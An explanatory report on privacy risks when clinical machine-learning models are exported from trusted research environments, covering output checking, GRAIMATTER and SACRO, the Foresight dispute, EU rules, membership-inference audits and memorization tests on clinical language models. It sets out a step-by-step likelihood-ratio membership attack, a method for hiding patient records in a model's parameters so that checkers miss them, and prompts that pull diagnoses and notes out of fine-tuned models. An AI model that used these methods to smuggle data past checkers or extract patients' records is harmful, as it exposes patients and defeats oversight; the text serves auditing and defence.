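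This classification depends on what is practical, and Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. If the first researcher replaced the forbidden split by sex with a regression of HIV status on one yes-or-no variable for being a woman, the results would be 0.101, the share of men with HIV, and −0.075, the difference for women. A reader who knows that there are 117 women could add the two numbers, multiply by 117 and get 3, the number of women with HIV that the checker refused to release. A human checker can easily spot a regression this small.

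### Why a trained model defeats the checker

Ritchie and colleagues explain why checkers should not treat a neural network as a safe statistic, which they could release with little scrutiny. A network looks at first like a very large regression because its parameters summarize all the patients together, and retraining with one more patient changes all of them.

The most obvious problem is the size of machine learning models. They can have millions of parameters, usually in a file that a person cannot read, while a very large statistical model might have about a hundred coefficients. The two kinds of model also have different purposes. A statistician who wants to know whether people with high blood pressure are more likely to develop kidney failure does not need precise results for individual patients. A developer wants an accurate prediction for each patient, so training tends to fit the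 model to unusual patients too, and an attacker can use these cases to find out who was in the training data.

Some models contain the records themselves. A nearest-neighbor model predicts a new patient's risk by finding, for example, the five most similar past patients and counting how many of them developed kidney failure, so the saved model includes the record of every patient in the training set. A support vector machine draws a boundary between patients who developed the disease and those who did not, and its file usually includes the records of patients near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) warns that a researcher may well export such a file without realizing that it contains patient records. The paper adds that a saved neural network may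 also include the names of the variables in the training data and the state of the training program when it stopped.

A dishonest researcher could use the same file to smuggle records out. Each parameter is a number with many digits, and the last few barely affect the predictions. Overwriting one byte in each of 10 million parameters would store 10 megabytes of text, enough for about 5,000 discharge letters of 2,000 characters each. The model would still work, and a checker would see nothing odd. Ritchie and colleagues know of no evidence that researchers have hidden data in ordinary statistical results, where doing so takes a lot of effort for little reward. They regard the threat as more serious for models trained on scans or genomes, because a complete image or genome may be worth stealing.

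Even an honest checker with good software would need to decide what counts as a disclosure. If an attacker reconstructs a blurred scan of an unusual tumor, the clinicians who treated the patient might recognize it even though no pixel matches exactly. Computer scientists tend to judge such attacks by how often they are right, whereas the people who run secure environments often want to prevent anyone from believing they have identified a patient, even if the belief is wrong. In *How can we be sure that machine learning models don't inadvertently breach privacy*, Felix Ritchie compares a unique combination of parameters to a needle, which is a problem in a sofa, though it is less clear that anyone must search a haystack for one before sitting on it.

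Of the 22 operators in the 2022 interviews, five allowed researchers to export AI models, eight prohibited it and five were prepared to consider it. Nine said that algorithms, software and scripts were very hard to check because someone could hide individual records in them. According to Ritchie and colleagues, one practical advantage is that a team may export hundreds of tables but seldom more than one finished model, so operators can examine each model in detail.

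### What GRAIMATTER recommended

In 2022 a group of British universities led by Dundee spent eight months on this problem in the GRAIMATTER project, and DARE UK published the project's recommendations. The team planned for three risks: a researcher including records in a model by mistake, a researcher hiding them there on purpose, and an outsider attacking the model after its release.

It found that staff can measure a model's risk, for example by simulating attacks with records that the developers kept out of training. But no single score separated safe models from unsafe ones. The right threshold depended on the data and the type of model, so it recommended several tests and an expert to interpret them. Secure environments would need to hire someone with substantial machine learning experience or pay for outside expertise, and checking a model would cost more than checking a table for the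 foreseeable future.

The project also wrote "safe wrappers", code that researchers add to their own programs to steer them toward safer models, and suggested differential privacy as another built-in protection. It considered neither sufficient and wanted staff to test the finished model anyway. For models trained with differential privacy, testing is a reasonable precaution when ε is large or the program may contain errors.

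Another option is to keep the model inside the environment and only let outsiders send it questions. GRAIMATTER also asked ethics committees to consider later uses before they approve a project. A hospital trust that commissions a model to sort emergency patients may want to share it with other trusts, and the committee that approved the original research may never have considered that.

The team deliberately let each environment choose its own combination of controls. This suits facilities with different skills and budgets, but it also means two environments could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

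### The SACRO tools

A follow-up project, SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), aimed to reduce the checkers' workload. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs*, by Preen, Albashir and colleagues, describes free software that applies disclosure rules while researchers work. A researcher who produces a table with a count of 3 can learn about the problem at once instead of waiting days for a refusal. The software is meant to help human checkers and leaves the decision to them. Operators are likely to welcome this, since none of the 22 interviewed believed software could replace people.

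DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)* describes tools that evaluate privacy risk and support an AI project from its start to the final output. SACRO also extended GRAIMATTER's tests for models and added guidance for staff. The original project's November 2023 report listed more complex models and other types of data as work still to do.

Data services and researchers have begun to try SACRO in their own work. Elizabeth Green, who works on it at the University of the West of England, describes some early problems. The software failed for people with old versions of their statistics package, and it did not recognize a common Stata command that creates variables and runs a regression in one step, so users had to do it in two. These problems are minor and easy to fix, but they arose with ordinary regressions, which checkers have understood for decades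 and which are much easier to check than a neural network trained on millions of patients.

### What may leave a British environment

NHS England's basic rule is that nothing personally identifiable may leave its environment. It used to refuse any output with more than 1,000 rows or 30 columns, but NHS England's *Output your results* reports that it has dropped this limit and is monitoring the effect on its staff. The limit crudely controlled how much information one release could contain, so removing it leaves more to the checkers' judgment.

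Some regional environments now have procedures for exporting models. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) explains how researchers should assess and manage a model's privacy risks before exporting it. The Health Informatics Centre in Dundee also has an established process. According to its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, staff may ask a team to fill in a form about its model at the start of the project, so that they can raise problems before the team spends months on training.

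### The dispute over Foresight

The largest British test of this approach is Foresight, a model of coded medical events that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained inside NHS England's environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data cover 57 million people and more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. Like Comet, Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's history. The records and the trained model were to stay inside the environment, and Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the computers, could not see either.

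NHS England paused the project in June 2025. The records included data from general practitioners (GPs) that the health service had collected for research on COVID-19. A committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) complained that nobody had told it the data were being used to train an AI model. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee also asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner.

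medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, made its own complaint to the regulator in July 2025. medConfidential (2025) argued that NHS England had not shown how it met its obligations. The public register of data uses contained one line from 2020, which did not describe Foresight, a project that began in 2023.

medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account of the people behind the project, reports that the Information Commissioner held NHS England legally responsible for the data and accepted that Foresight was COVID-19 research. It also reports that other projects using the same data later went to the Advisory Group for Data and that most needed improvements, while Foresight never went. The account quotes the researchers' August 2026 preprint. By the time of the pause, the researchers had trained several versions of the model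 and measured the accuracy of its predictions, but had not yet asked to export even those summary results.

Doctors and campaigners objected to what researchers used the records for and how the project gained approval, not to any leak from the model. A privacy budget would not have addressed these objections, because a version of Foresight trained at ε = 1 would still have used COVID-19 records to build a general predictor of disease. As far as anyone has reported, the safeguards on the setting and the outputs worked. Critics think the safeguard on projects failed, which is the one that depends most on the judgment and candor of the institutions involved.

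medConfidential also disputes whether a large model should ever leave. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group argues that researchers can test a model inside the environment and then publish what they have learned, for example that a drug helps certain patients more than others. Other scientists can assess and challenge a finding like that, whereas nobody can easily check a file of several gigabytes that may include patient data. This is a good argument for research whose purpose is a finding. A hospital that wants a risk estimate for the patient in bed 12 needs access to the model itself, so the operator must either release it or let the hospital send questions to it.

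### The European rules

The European Union has put a similar system into law with Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space. Researchers and companies can apply to a national health data access body for a permit to reuse health records. Permits can cover training and testing algorithms, including AI systems. Permit holders must work in a "secure processing environment", the Regulation's term for a trusted research environment. Only people named in the permit may enter, and the environment must log what they do there.

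Users may download only non-personal data, including anonymized statistics, and the Regulation forbids them to try to re-identify anyone. The European Commission has until March 2027 to set the detailed technical requirements for the environments, and most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029.

A table with adequate counts should satisfy the download rule, but it is less certain that a trained model would. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must carry only an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from its parameters or obtain it by querying the model. An access body that receives a request to download a model will therefore need evidence about possible attacks. A developer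 who had trained the model with a small ε could offer the resulting privacy guarantee as part of that evidence.

### The losses nobody adds up

Advocates of a privacy budget object that checkers usually judge each output alone. In the example of the kidney clinic, both totals satisfied the rule, and the disclosure came from combining them. If an environment has released 200 tables about the same patients, there are 19,900 pairs that someone could subtract, and many more combinations of three or four. Some of the relevant figures may come from a hospital's annual report or another environment, so the checker never sees them. All 22 operators interviewed acknowledged that enough exported results could together re-identify someone.

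Models have the same problem. An attacker who combines the scores from 20 models of the same patients can learn more than a test of any one model suggests. Minimum counts and tests of single models do not measure this cumulative privacy loss, so an environment that relies on them cannot track how much has already occurred.

Operators reply that such a total measures what an ideal attacker could learn, while much of their protection comes from having few attackers. Approved researchers can already see the records, so they have little reason to reconstruct them from published results. They have also signed contracts, and misuse could lead to legal penalties and loss of access for their institutions. Adding noise would make every honest study less accurate to prevent an attack that operators have not seen. Ritchie and colleagues also list restricting machine learning to an environment's most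 trusted users as a possible control.

This reply is convincing for people inside the environment but weaker for published tables and exported models, whose readers and users may have signed nothing. Kerasidou and colleagues warn that a model may pass between several organizations after its release, and that it may then be unclear who is legally responsible if it exposes a patient. An operator can extend the contract to the first recipient, but it cannot bind everyone who later obtains a copy. If it keeps the model and answers queries only from approved users, the contracts still cover everyone with access. In either case, an operator that records every export can use those records to start the running account that a privacy budget requires.

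## The case for testing each model before release

A hospital can test its own model by attacking it before release. It knows whose records it used for training, so it can check every guess, which an outside attacker usually cannot do. Supporters of this approach want to choose safeguards based on how much the tests show a model reveals. If the tests find little risk, the hospital can release the model without adding noise or losing accuracy. If some patients are exposed, it can retrain the model or keep it on its own servers.

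*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tests should reflect how people will use the model. It considers what an attacker would already need to know and what more they would learn from the model. A public image generator that reproduces a real patient's brain scan in response to a generic request needs broader tests and tighter access than a hospital tool that leaks information only to someone who already has the patient's chart.

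European developers also have a legal reason to test. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells regulators to assess claims of model anonymity case by case, and lists resistance to state-of-the-art attacks among the evidence a developer can offer. Slides from the EDPB (2025) name the relevant attacks, including membership inference, attribute inference and the reconstruction of training data.

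### Membership inference as a statistical test

Most audits use membership inference, because it has a yes-or-no answer and stronger attacks often build on it. In *Study Reveals Privacy Risks in Medical AI* (2026), an announcement from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, Kaissis says an attacker needs access to the model, a record belonging to the target, and some comparison models of their own.

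The simplest attack uses no comparison models and assumes that any record on which the model is very confident was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) on a model that classifies small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of photographs on which the model was most confident, where the attack should have been most reliable, because some photographs are easy for any good model, whether or not they were in its training data.

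Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a woman's chest X-ray helped to train a pneumonia detector. The likelihood-ratio attack compares the detector with reference models, some trained with her X-ray and some without it.

1. He trains 100 reference models on data that include her X-ray and 100 on data that do not.
2. He asks every model for the probability of the correct diagnosis and converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the answers roughly follow a bell curve.
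3. The models trained without her X-ray have an average score of 2.0, equivalent to 88% confidence. The models trained with it have an average of 3.0, or 95%. In both groups the standard deviation is 0.5.
4. The hospital's model gives a score of 3.2, or 96%. Under the two bell curves, this score is about 16 times as probable if her X-ray was in the training data as if it was not.

The attacker then guesses that she was in the data if this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. Statisticians have proved that a test of this kind detects the most true cases at any given rate of false alarms. The attack approximates the ideal test, because it uses only the model's confidence.

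An auditor can use the same two bell curves to calculate how exposed a record is. If μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models trained with the record, and μ_out and σ_out are those from models trained without it, then

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z. For the woman's X-ray, the means differ by 1.0 and the denominator is about 0.71, so the AUC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. Knolle and colleagues use this formula to score each record separately.

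### Why an average score is not enough

Because an average can hide a few exposed patients, Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring how many people in the training data an attack can detect while wrongly flagging very few people outside it, such as one in a thousand.

Even the detection rate at a low false alarm rate is an average if the auditor pools everyone's records. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found a record that an attack could detect 99.9% of the time at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Across the whole dataset, the attack detected only 4% of records at that false alarm rate.

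### The audit of seven clinical datasets

Knolle and colleagues applied record-by-record scoring to seven clinical datasets: two collections of chest X-rays, photographs of skin conditions, retinal images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. The largest had 418,007 records of 201,213 patients. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, mostly small networks with about 1.5 million parameters, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore used to train about 100 models and left out of about 100 others.

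Finding one of a patient's records in the training data shows that the patient was in it, so the team used each patient's highest record score as the patient's score. They also put all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. In early trials they had split the records at random, which made patients with several similar records look safer than they were, because a model trained without one of a woman's mammograms might still have been trained on another that was almost the same.

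In all seven datasets, attacks on the pooled records did little better than guessing, but each dataset had a small group of patients whose attack scores were very high, in some cases close to 1.0. The researchers had used standard methods to stop the models from fitting the training data too closely, so careless training does not explain the result. Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker had only part of their record, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs on arrival at the emergency department.

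The team then trained larger models on the skin photographs. The dataset does not identify patients, so they treated each of its 16,523 images as coming from a different person.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
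| Same transformer, larger images | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

One in ten would be about 1,650 people. The larger models were also much better at diagnosis, so a hospital would have good reason to prefer them. The final jump came from using larger images with the same size of network, which suggests that the detail in the input matters as well as the number of parameters. To save computing time, the team kept the training settings it had tuned for the small network, and better settings might have lowered the risk for the large ones. Risk also rose with model size on one of the chest X-ray collections, although it was lower overall.

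### Which patients face the highest risk

Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest scores in each dataset with the full dataset. In the emergency department data, this riskiest 1% contained 31% more records from Black patients than expected from their share of the dataset, 18% more from patients with cancer, and 126% more from patients insured by Medicaid, the US public program for people on low incomes. Among the mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the riskiest 1% as in the full dataset. The mammogram models had been trained only to estimate breast density, without labels showing which images contained suspicious findings.

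The researchers attribute part of the pattern to group size. A model trains on few examples of unusual patients, so each one has more influence on what it learns. Groups that made up less than a fifth of a dataset were the most likely to be overrepresented, but the correlation was weak to moderate, so other factors must matter too. The comparison shows which groups are most common among a dataset's riskiest records, but not how high the risk is. In a dataset with low overall risk, even the top 1% may be fairly safe.

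### An attack on two public models

The 200 models per dataset gave the auditors far more information than most attackers would have, so Knolle and colleagues also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download. They used a newer method that needs only one or two reference models. For their one reference model, they used a third public model trained on X-rays from another collection. An attacker could do the same on an ordinary computer.

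The test used 25,000 X-rays from a Stanford hospital, which had supplied the training data for one model, and 25,000 from a Boston hospital, which had supplied the data for the other. The attack reached an AUC of 0.61 on the Stanford model and 0.65 on the Boston one. Because each model's training patients came from one hospital and the comparison patients came from the other, some of this success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images rather than memorization of individual patients. That distinction hardly matters to an employer who wants to know whether an applicant was treated at the Boston hospital, but it makes 0.61 and 0.65 poor estimates of how much the models retained about each person.

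### How reliable the measurements are

Random error cannot explain scores close to 1.0. With 100 models on each side, a record that the models have not memorized will usually score within about 0.04 of 0.5. Taking each patient's highest score inflates the results for patients with many records. If a woman had 20 mammograms, none memorized, and their errors were independent, her highest score would average about 0.58. That overstates how much the models memorized, but it is far below 0.95.

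*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) points out a more serious, systematic error. Auditors usually draw the training sets for all their models from one fixed pool of records. Any two models therefore share many records and behave more alike than models trained on entirely new patients would. This makes the bell curves too narrow, so the gap between them looks larger than it is. The paper's simplest correction doubles the measured variance when each model gets half of the pool, as in Knolle and colleagues' audit. This would lower the AUC for the woman's X-ray from 0.92 to 0.84.

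This correction assumes that all the variation between models comes from the choice of training records. Some of it comes from randomness in training, so the correction can be too large, as it was in one of Jälkö and colleagues' own tests. They prefer a version that separates the two sources, but it requires training more models. With either version, the clinical audit probably overstates the risk from an attacker who has only similar data, and the share of skin images above 0.95 would be lower after correction. The main finding still holds, since even the simple correction would only reduce a score of 0.999 to 0.986.

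In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue that researchers often test the LiRA attack on models that fit their training data too closely, and with assumptions that favor the attacker. On a standard set of photographs, the attack detected 10.3% of the training examples at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Better training reduced this to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced it to 0.5% and also made the model more accurate.

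They also object to tests in which half of the candidates are in the training data. Suppose an attacker has records for 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in a hospital's training data, and his attack detects 2.7% of them with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. He would correctly identify about three people and wrongly identify about ten, so anyone he named could plausibly deny being in the data.

This is reassuring if the attacker needs proof, but less so if he is an insurer willing to raise premiums on a suspicion, and the ten people he wrongly accuses may suffer too. Jebreel and Sánchez also used no medical data. Knolle and colleagues did, and they still found exposed patients after taking precautions against fitting the training data too closely. Their most exposed models had been pretrained on millions of other images, a step that had protected the models in Jebreel and Sánchez's tests.

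Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the attack with new random choices in training. At very low false alarm rates, different runs flagged different records, although a ranking of all records by risk was more stable. A hospital therefore cannot run one audit, remove the flagged patients and assume everyone else is safe.

### What an audit costs

Knolle and colleagues estimate that all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A hospital could afford that, but the experiments used small networks and shrank most images to 64 × 64 pixels. Training 200 copies of a large language model, or of a model like Comet, would be impractical for almost anyone.

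Methods that need less computation provide less information. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the ratio between a model's average error on new data and on its training data closely tracks the attack's success. A developer can calculate that ratio without reference models, but it describes the whole model and cannot identify the few patients at high risk. The method in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) has the same limit because it also produces one score per model.

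Smaller organizations also lack usable software. According to *PANAME* (2025), CNIL, the French data protection regulator, and its partners are developing a shared library of tests because the methods are scattered across academic papers and the existing code needs a lot of work before a company can use it. They sought volunteers to try the library in spring 2026 and planned to publish it that autumn. The form in CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) includes a question about whether applicants can supply reference models and, if not, what prevents them.

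### Lower and upper bounds

An audit gives a lower bound on the risk. If an attack succeeds, the model leaks at least that much, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. The likelihood-ratio attack detected about ten times as many people at low false alarm rates as earlier methods, so a model that passed an audit in 2020 could have failed in 2022. By then, a hospital that had published the model's parameters could not have withdrawn them. An audit also covers only the types of leak that the auditors test for. A model that writes text can have a low membership score and still repeat patients' notes, so auditors must check for that too.

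A privacy budget gives an upper bound on risk that covers attacks nobody has invented yet, but it may be far above the real risk. It can be put on the same scale as the lower bound from a measured attack. With δ = 0, the highest AUC that any attack can reach against a model trained under a budget of ε is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is also the highest confidence an attacker can reach starting from even odds. Solving for ε gives the smallest ε consistent with a measured AUC. The table lists this value for AUCs before and after Jälkö and colleagues' simple correction.

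| Measured AUC for one record | Smallest possible ε | AUC after correction | Smallest possible ε after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.95 | 2.9 |

If a hospital trained a model without differential privacy and found a patient with a corrected AUC of 0.95, the model would have exceeded any privacy budget (ε) below about 2.9 for that patient. If the highest corrected AUC was 0.60, the hospital would know only that ε was at least 0.4, because a stronger attack, or a patient who was not in the audit, might reveal a greater privacy loss.

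### Using an audit to check a budget

The two methods work well together because an audit can expose errors in a program meant to satisfy a budget. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on audits. Researchers have found errors in software for DP-SGD and other private methods, and most published versions of one standard algorithm were not differentially private at all.

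Suppose a vendor says that its training program satisfies ε = 1. An auditor plants artificial records in the data, called canaries, and tries to detect them in the finished model. If the attack detects 8% of the canaries with a false alarm rate of 1%, then ε must be at least ln(8), or about 2.1, so the vendor's claim is false. To rule out chance, methods based on these error rates typically require about a thousand training runs or more. Newer methods need only one run, but they often miss much of the leakage in DP-SGD, so an audit that uses them might approve a program that leaks twice as much as its vendor claims.

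Audits are also useful when a developer chooses a large ε to preserve accuracy. The guarantee then rules out very little, so the case for releasing the model depends on evidence that real attacks fail. A hospital could set a privacy budget to limit the damage from future attacks, then audit the model to see how much of that budget current attacks can exploit.

The reference models used in the audit are trained on the same patients' records and may leak as much as the model being tested, so the hospital should keep them inside its secure environment and delete them afterwards. Published audit results, such as a table of the riskiest subgroups, need the same checks as any other output.

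There is no agreed score above which a model should not be released. GRAIMATTER found no single threshold that suited every model, and *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* calls for clear criteria for when a detected leak requires action. A rule that no patient may score above 0.6 might block most of the large models in the dermatology experiment. A hospital would have to decide whether better diagnosis for thousands of future patients justifies exposing a few past ones, and the audit can at least estimate how many would be exposed.

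## Do clinical language models repeat patients' records?

A model can reproduce part of a patient's chart even when a membership attack on it does little better than guessing. Researchers have tested clinical models for this more direct leak since 2021 and have found anything from almost none to a great deal. The models have changed in that time, and the studies use different baselines. A model can complete a record correctly from general patterns as well as from memorization, so the best evidence comes from a comparison with patients whose notes were not in the training data.

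### Early tests on small models

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tried to recover patients' conditions from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence. They trained it on notes from MIMIC-III after giving every patient an invented name, because MIMIC-III contains no real ones. They then tested whether the model linked each name to the right diagnoses.

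BERT's ranking of diagnosis codes for named patients reached an AUC of 0.61, which is better than chance, but a list that ignored the name and put the most common conditions first reached 0.93. Only 0.3% of the sentences mentioned a patient's last name, so BERT had few chances to learn which conditions went with which name. Lehman and colleagues then put the patient's name at the start of every sentence, but the score hardly changed. They warned that stronger attacks might succeed, and one they tried, which made the model generate text, gave mixed results.

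Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, compared BERT with GPT-2, which writes text one token at a time, as today's chatbots do. They defined leakage as the share of training snippets an attack flags as training data minus the share of other snippets it flags. GPT-2 leaked up to 7%. An attack would reach that figure if, for example, it flagged 57 of every 100 training snippets and 50 of every 100 others. The smallest model leaked about 2%. Leakage rose when the attack combined all the snippets from one admission or one patient.

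A later test of Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' records, also found limited but measurable membership leakage (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*). Membership tests like these provide little evidence about whether someone who doesn't already have a record's text could extract it from the model.

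### Models of coded events

An attacker can't extract sentences from a model trained on coded events, but the model can still reveal a diagnosis. Tonekaboni and colleagues gave such a model, EHRMamba2, different amounts of a patient's history and measured how well it predicted sensitive conditions removed from the input. The AUC for infectious diseases rose from 0.55 with basic facts such as age to 0.74 with the first 50 codes of the record. Results for substance abuse and mental illness followed the same pattern.

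Any good model should predict better with a longer patient history, so the researchers looked for predictions that the input did not justify. One record described a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls and soon went home, and 31% of the model's continuations included alcohol abuse. To check such cases, the researchers changed only the patient's age. If a prediction disappears when the age changes by a year or two, the model has probably tied it to one person. In the two cases described in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction stayed about the same at similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. The check is indirect because a model could tie a prediction to one patient through details other than age.

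Stibbe and colleagues made a firmer comparison by keeping some patients out of training. They gave their model up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and had it generate the next 100. It did better with more context for all patients, and it was never more than about 0.7 percentage points better on patients from the training data. They also tested 600 patients with depression by giving the model just enough of each history to single the patient out. The diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for held-out patients. This test could have missed some memorization, because the diagnosis may come much later in the record than the generated text reaches.

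Their most sensitive test added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history. Because the label was random, a model could predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for the rest, a real but weak effect. When the researchers overtrained the same type of model on only 1,000 patients, the AUC reached 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorization. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) make the general argument for such labels in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*.

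The difference between these two results is probably due in large part to the number of parameters per patient. The full model had 49.5 million parameters for 228,508 patients, or about 217 per patient, while the overtrained one had 49,500 per patient. A model with 9 billion parameters trained on 27,000 patients has more than 300,000 per patient. This ratio is a crude measure because a large language model also uses its parameters for what it learned earlier. Still, weak results from small models of coded events should not reassure a hospital that plans to train a large model on its notes.

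### Inpatient records at Yale

Li and colleagues tested larger models on real notes with the identifiers left in. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on the 10,000 inpatient records from Yale, then gave each model the beginning of a record and checked whether its output shared 30 consecutive tokens with the original.

With the first 50 tokens as input, this happened in 2.3% of outputs from one model and 4.6% from the other, and never before fine-tuning. With 500 tokens, it happened in 28% and 31%. Before fine-tuning, when the models had never read the records, the rates with 500 tokens were already 7% and 9%, so many of the matches must be stock phrases. Fine-tuning accounts for about 21 percentage points. To use the longer input, an attacker would already need the first 500 tokens of a record, which is more than a page.

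One of the fine-tuned models reproduced 3,192 identifiers across 10,000 outputs, and the researchers checked each against the patient's notes. There were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The total overstates the problem, because some of the names may belong to doctors, as in the paper's example of a signed radiology report. Li and colleagues also give no figure for the model before fine-tuning, when it would have guessed some ages correctly.

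They then read 200 outputs that overlapped heavily with the original records. These contained 98 sensitive details that are not standard identifiers, including 19 histories of substance use or abuse. The outputs also contained 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, though 23 of them were only the patient's gender.

The most useful result for developers is that stopping training when a model's predictions on new patients stop improving reduces memorization but does not prevent it. The researchers saved one model after each pass through the data, called an epoch. Memorization had already increased substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while predictions on new patients kept improving until the seventh. At the seventh epoch, when a careful developer would stop, 7.5% of outputs contained a 30-token match. By the tenth, 11.6% did, and diagnostic accuracy had begun to fall.

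Later training may not remove memorized text. Li and colleagues tested Meditron, a model pretrained on medical texts, before and after it was fine-tuned to answer exam questions. Of the clinical guideline passages that either version had memorized, up to 87% were memorized by both, depending on the length of the input.

### The family-practice study

Ronaghi and colleagues present the strongest evidence of leakage. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for three epochs on the identifiable family-practice notes, then tested how well its output revealed a training patient's diagnosis, given what an attacker might realistically know. The table lists the results for six levels of attacker knowledge. The average covers depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV.

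| What the attacker knows | Average AUC | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same and the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same and some of the patient's medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Details of the latest appointment: name, date of birth, visit date, doctor, practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
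| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| All of these and the doctor's account of the present illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Facts that an acquaintance might know, such as someone's age and job, gave results close to guessing. Results improved sharply with appointment details, which a member of the household could read on a reminder card. The researchers removed medications that would reveal the diagnosis and excluded patients whose reason for the visit mentioned it.

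A model might still guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex. To rule this out, the team assembled 400 patients for each diagnosis. About half had notes in the training data and half did not, and about half of each group had the diagnosis. The groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. Given only public facts, the model did no better on patients in the training data than on the others. Given appointment details, its average AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data (0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV), so it had retained facts about these patients.

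The model also repeated patients' notes. When an attacker supplied the details of one appointment, 95.9% of the model's outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's own notes. These outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, even though the attacker had supplied details of only one visit.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The 95.9% includes stock phrases. In these outputs, 36% of the matching tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the matching passages also appeared in other patients' notes. The study did not report how often such matches occur for patients outside the training data. The remaining text is still worrying because most of what the model copied from sections on past illnesses was specific to the patient and clinically revealing.

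The AUCs for abortion and HIV also need careful reading, because they cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. The outputs mentioned abortion for 76 of the 200 patients in the training data, and HIV for 62. The published figures imply that the model correctly attributed an abortion to 58 of about 100 patients who had had one, and wrongly to one other patient. It attributed HIV to 31 of about 90 patients who had it, and to nobody who did not. If outputs that do not mention the diagnosis count as a "no", the AUCs fall to about 0.78 for abortion and 0.67 for HIV.

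An attacker would care most about how likely a disclosure is to be true, which depends on how common the condition is. About half the patients in each test had the diagnosis, but only 0.9% of patients in the full training data had HIV. The test produced no false HIV disclosures among about 110 patients, which is consistent with a true error rate as high as 2.7%. In that worst case, an attacker who tried 10,000 patients from the training data would get about 31 correct HIV disclosures and 270 false ones. For abortion, a diagnosis that 7.7% of patients had, the same calculation with the observed error rate gives about 440 correct disclosures and 90 false ones.

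The model was also overtrained. Its prediction error on notes from new patients rose from a low of 0.409 after the first epoch to 0.447 after the third, and the team tested the third-epoch version. A developer tracking this error would have stopped after one epoch. The Yale results suggest that some memorization would have remained, but Ronaghi and colleagues do not report how much.

Every patient in the training data had at least one of the six sensitive diagnoses, because the team wanted an upper bound on the harm from leakage. The notes also still contained names and dates. In the most successful attack, the attacker types in a patient's name, date of birth and visit date, which works only if the model has learned them. Removing these details before training would have blocked that attack, but might not block one that uses other facts about the patient.

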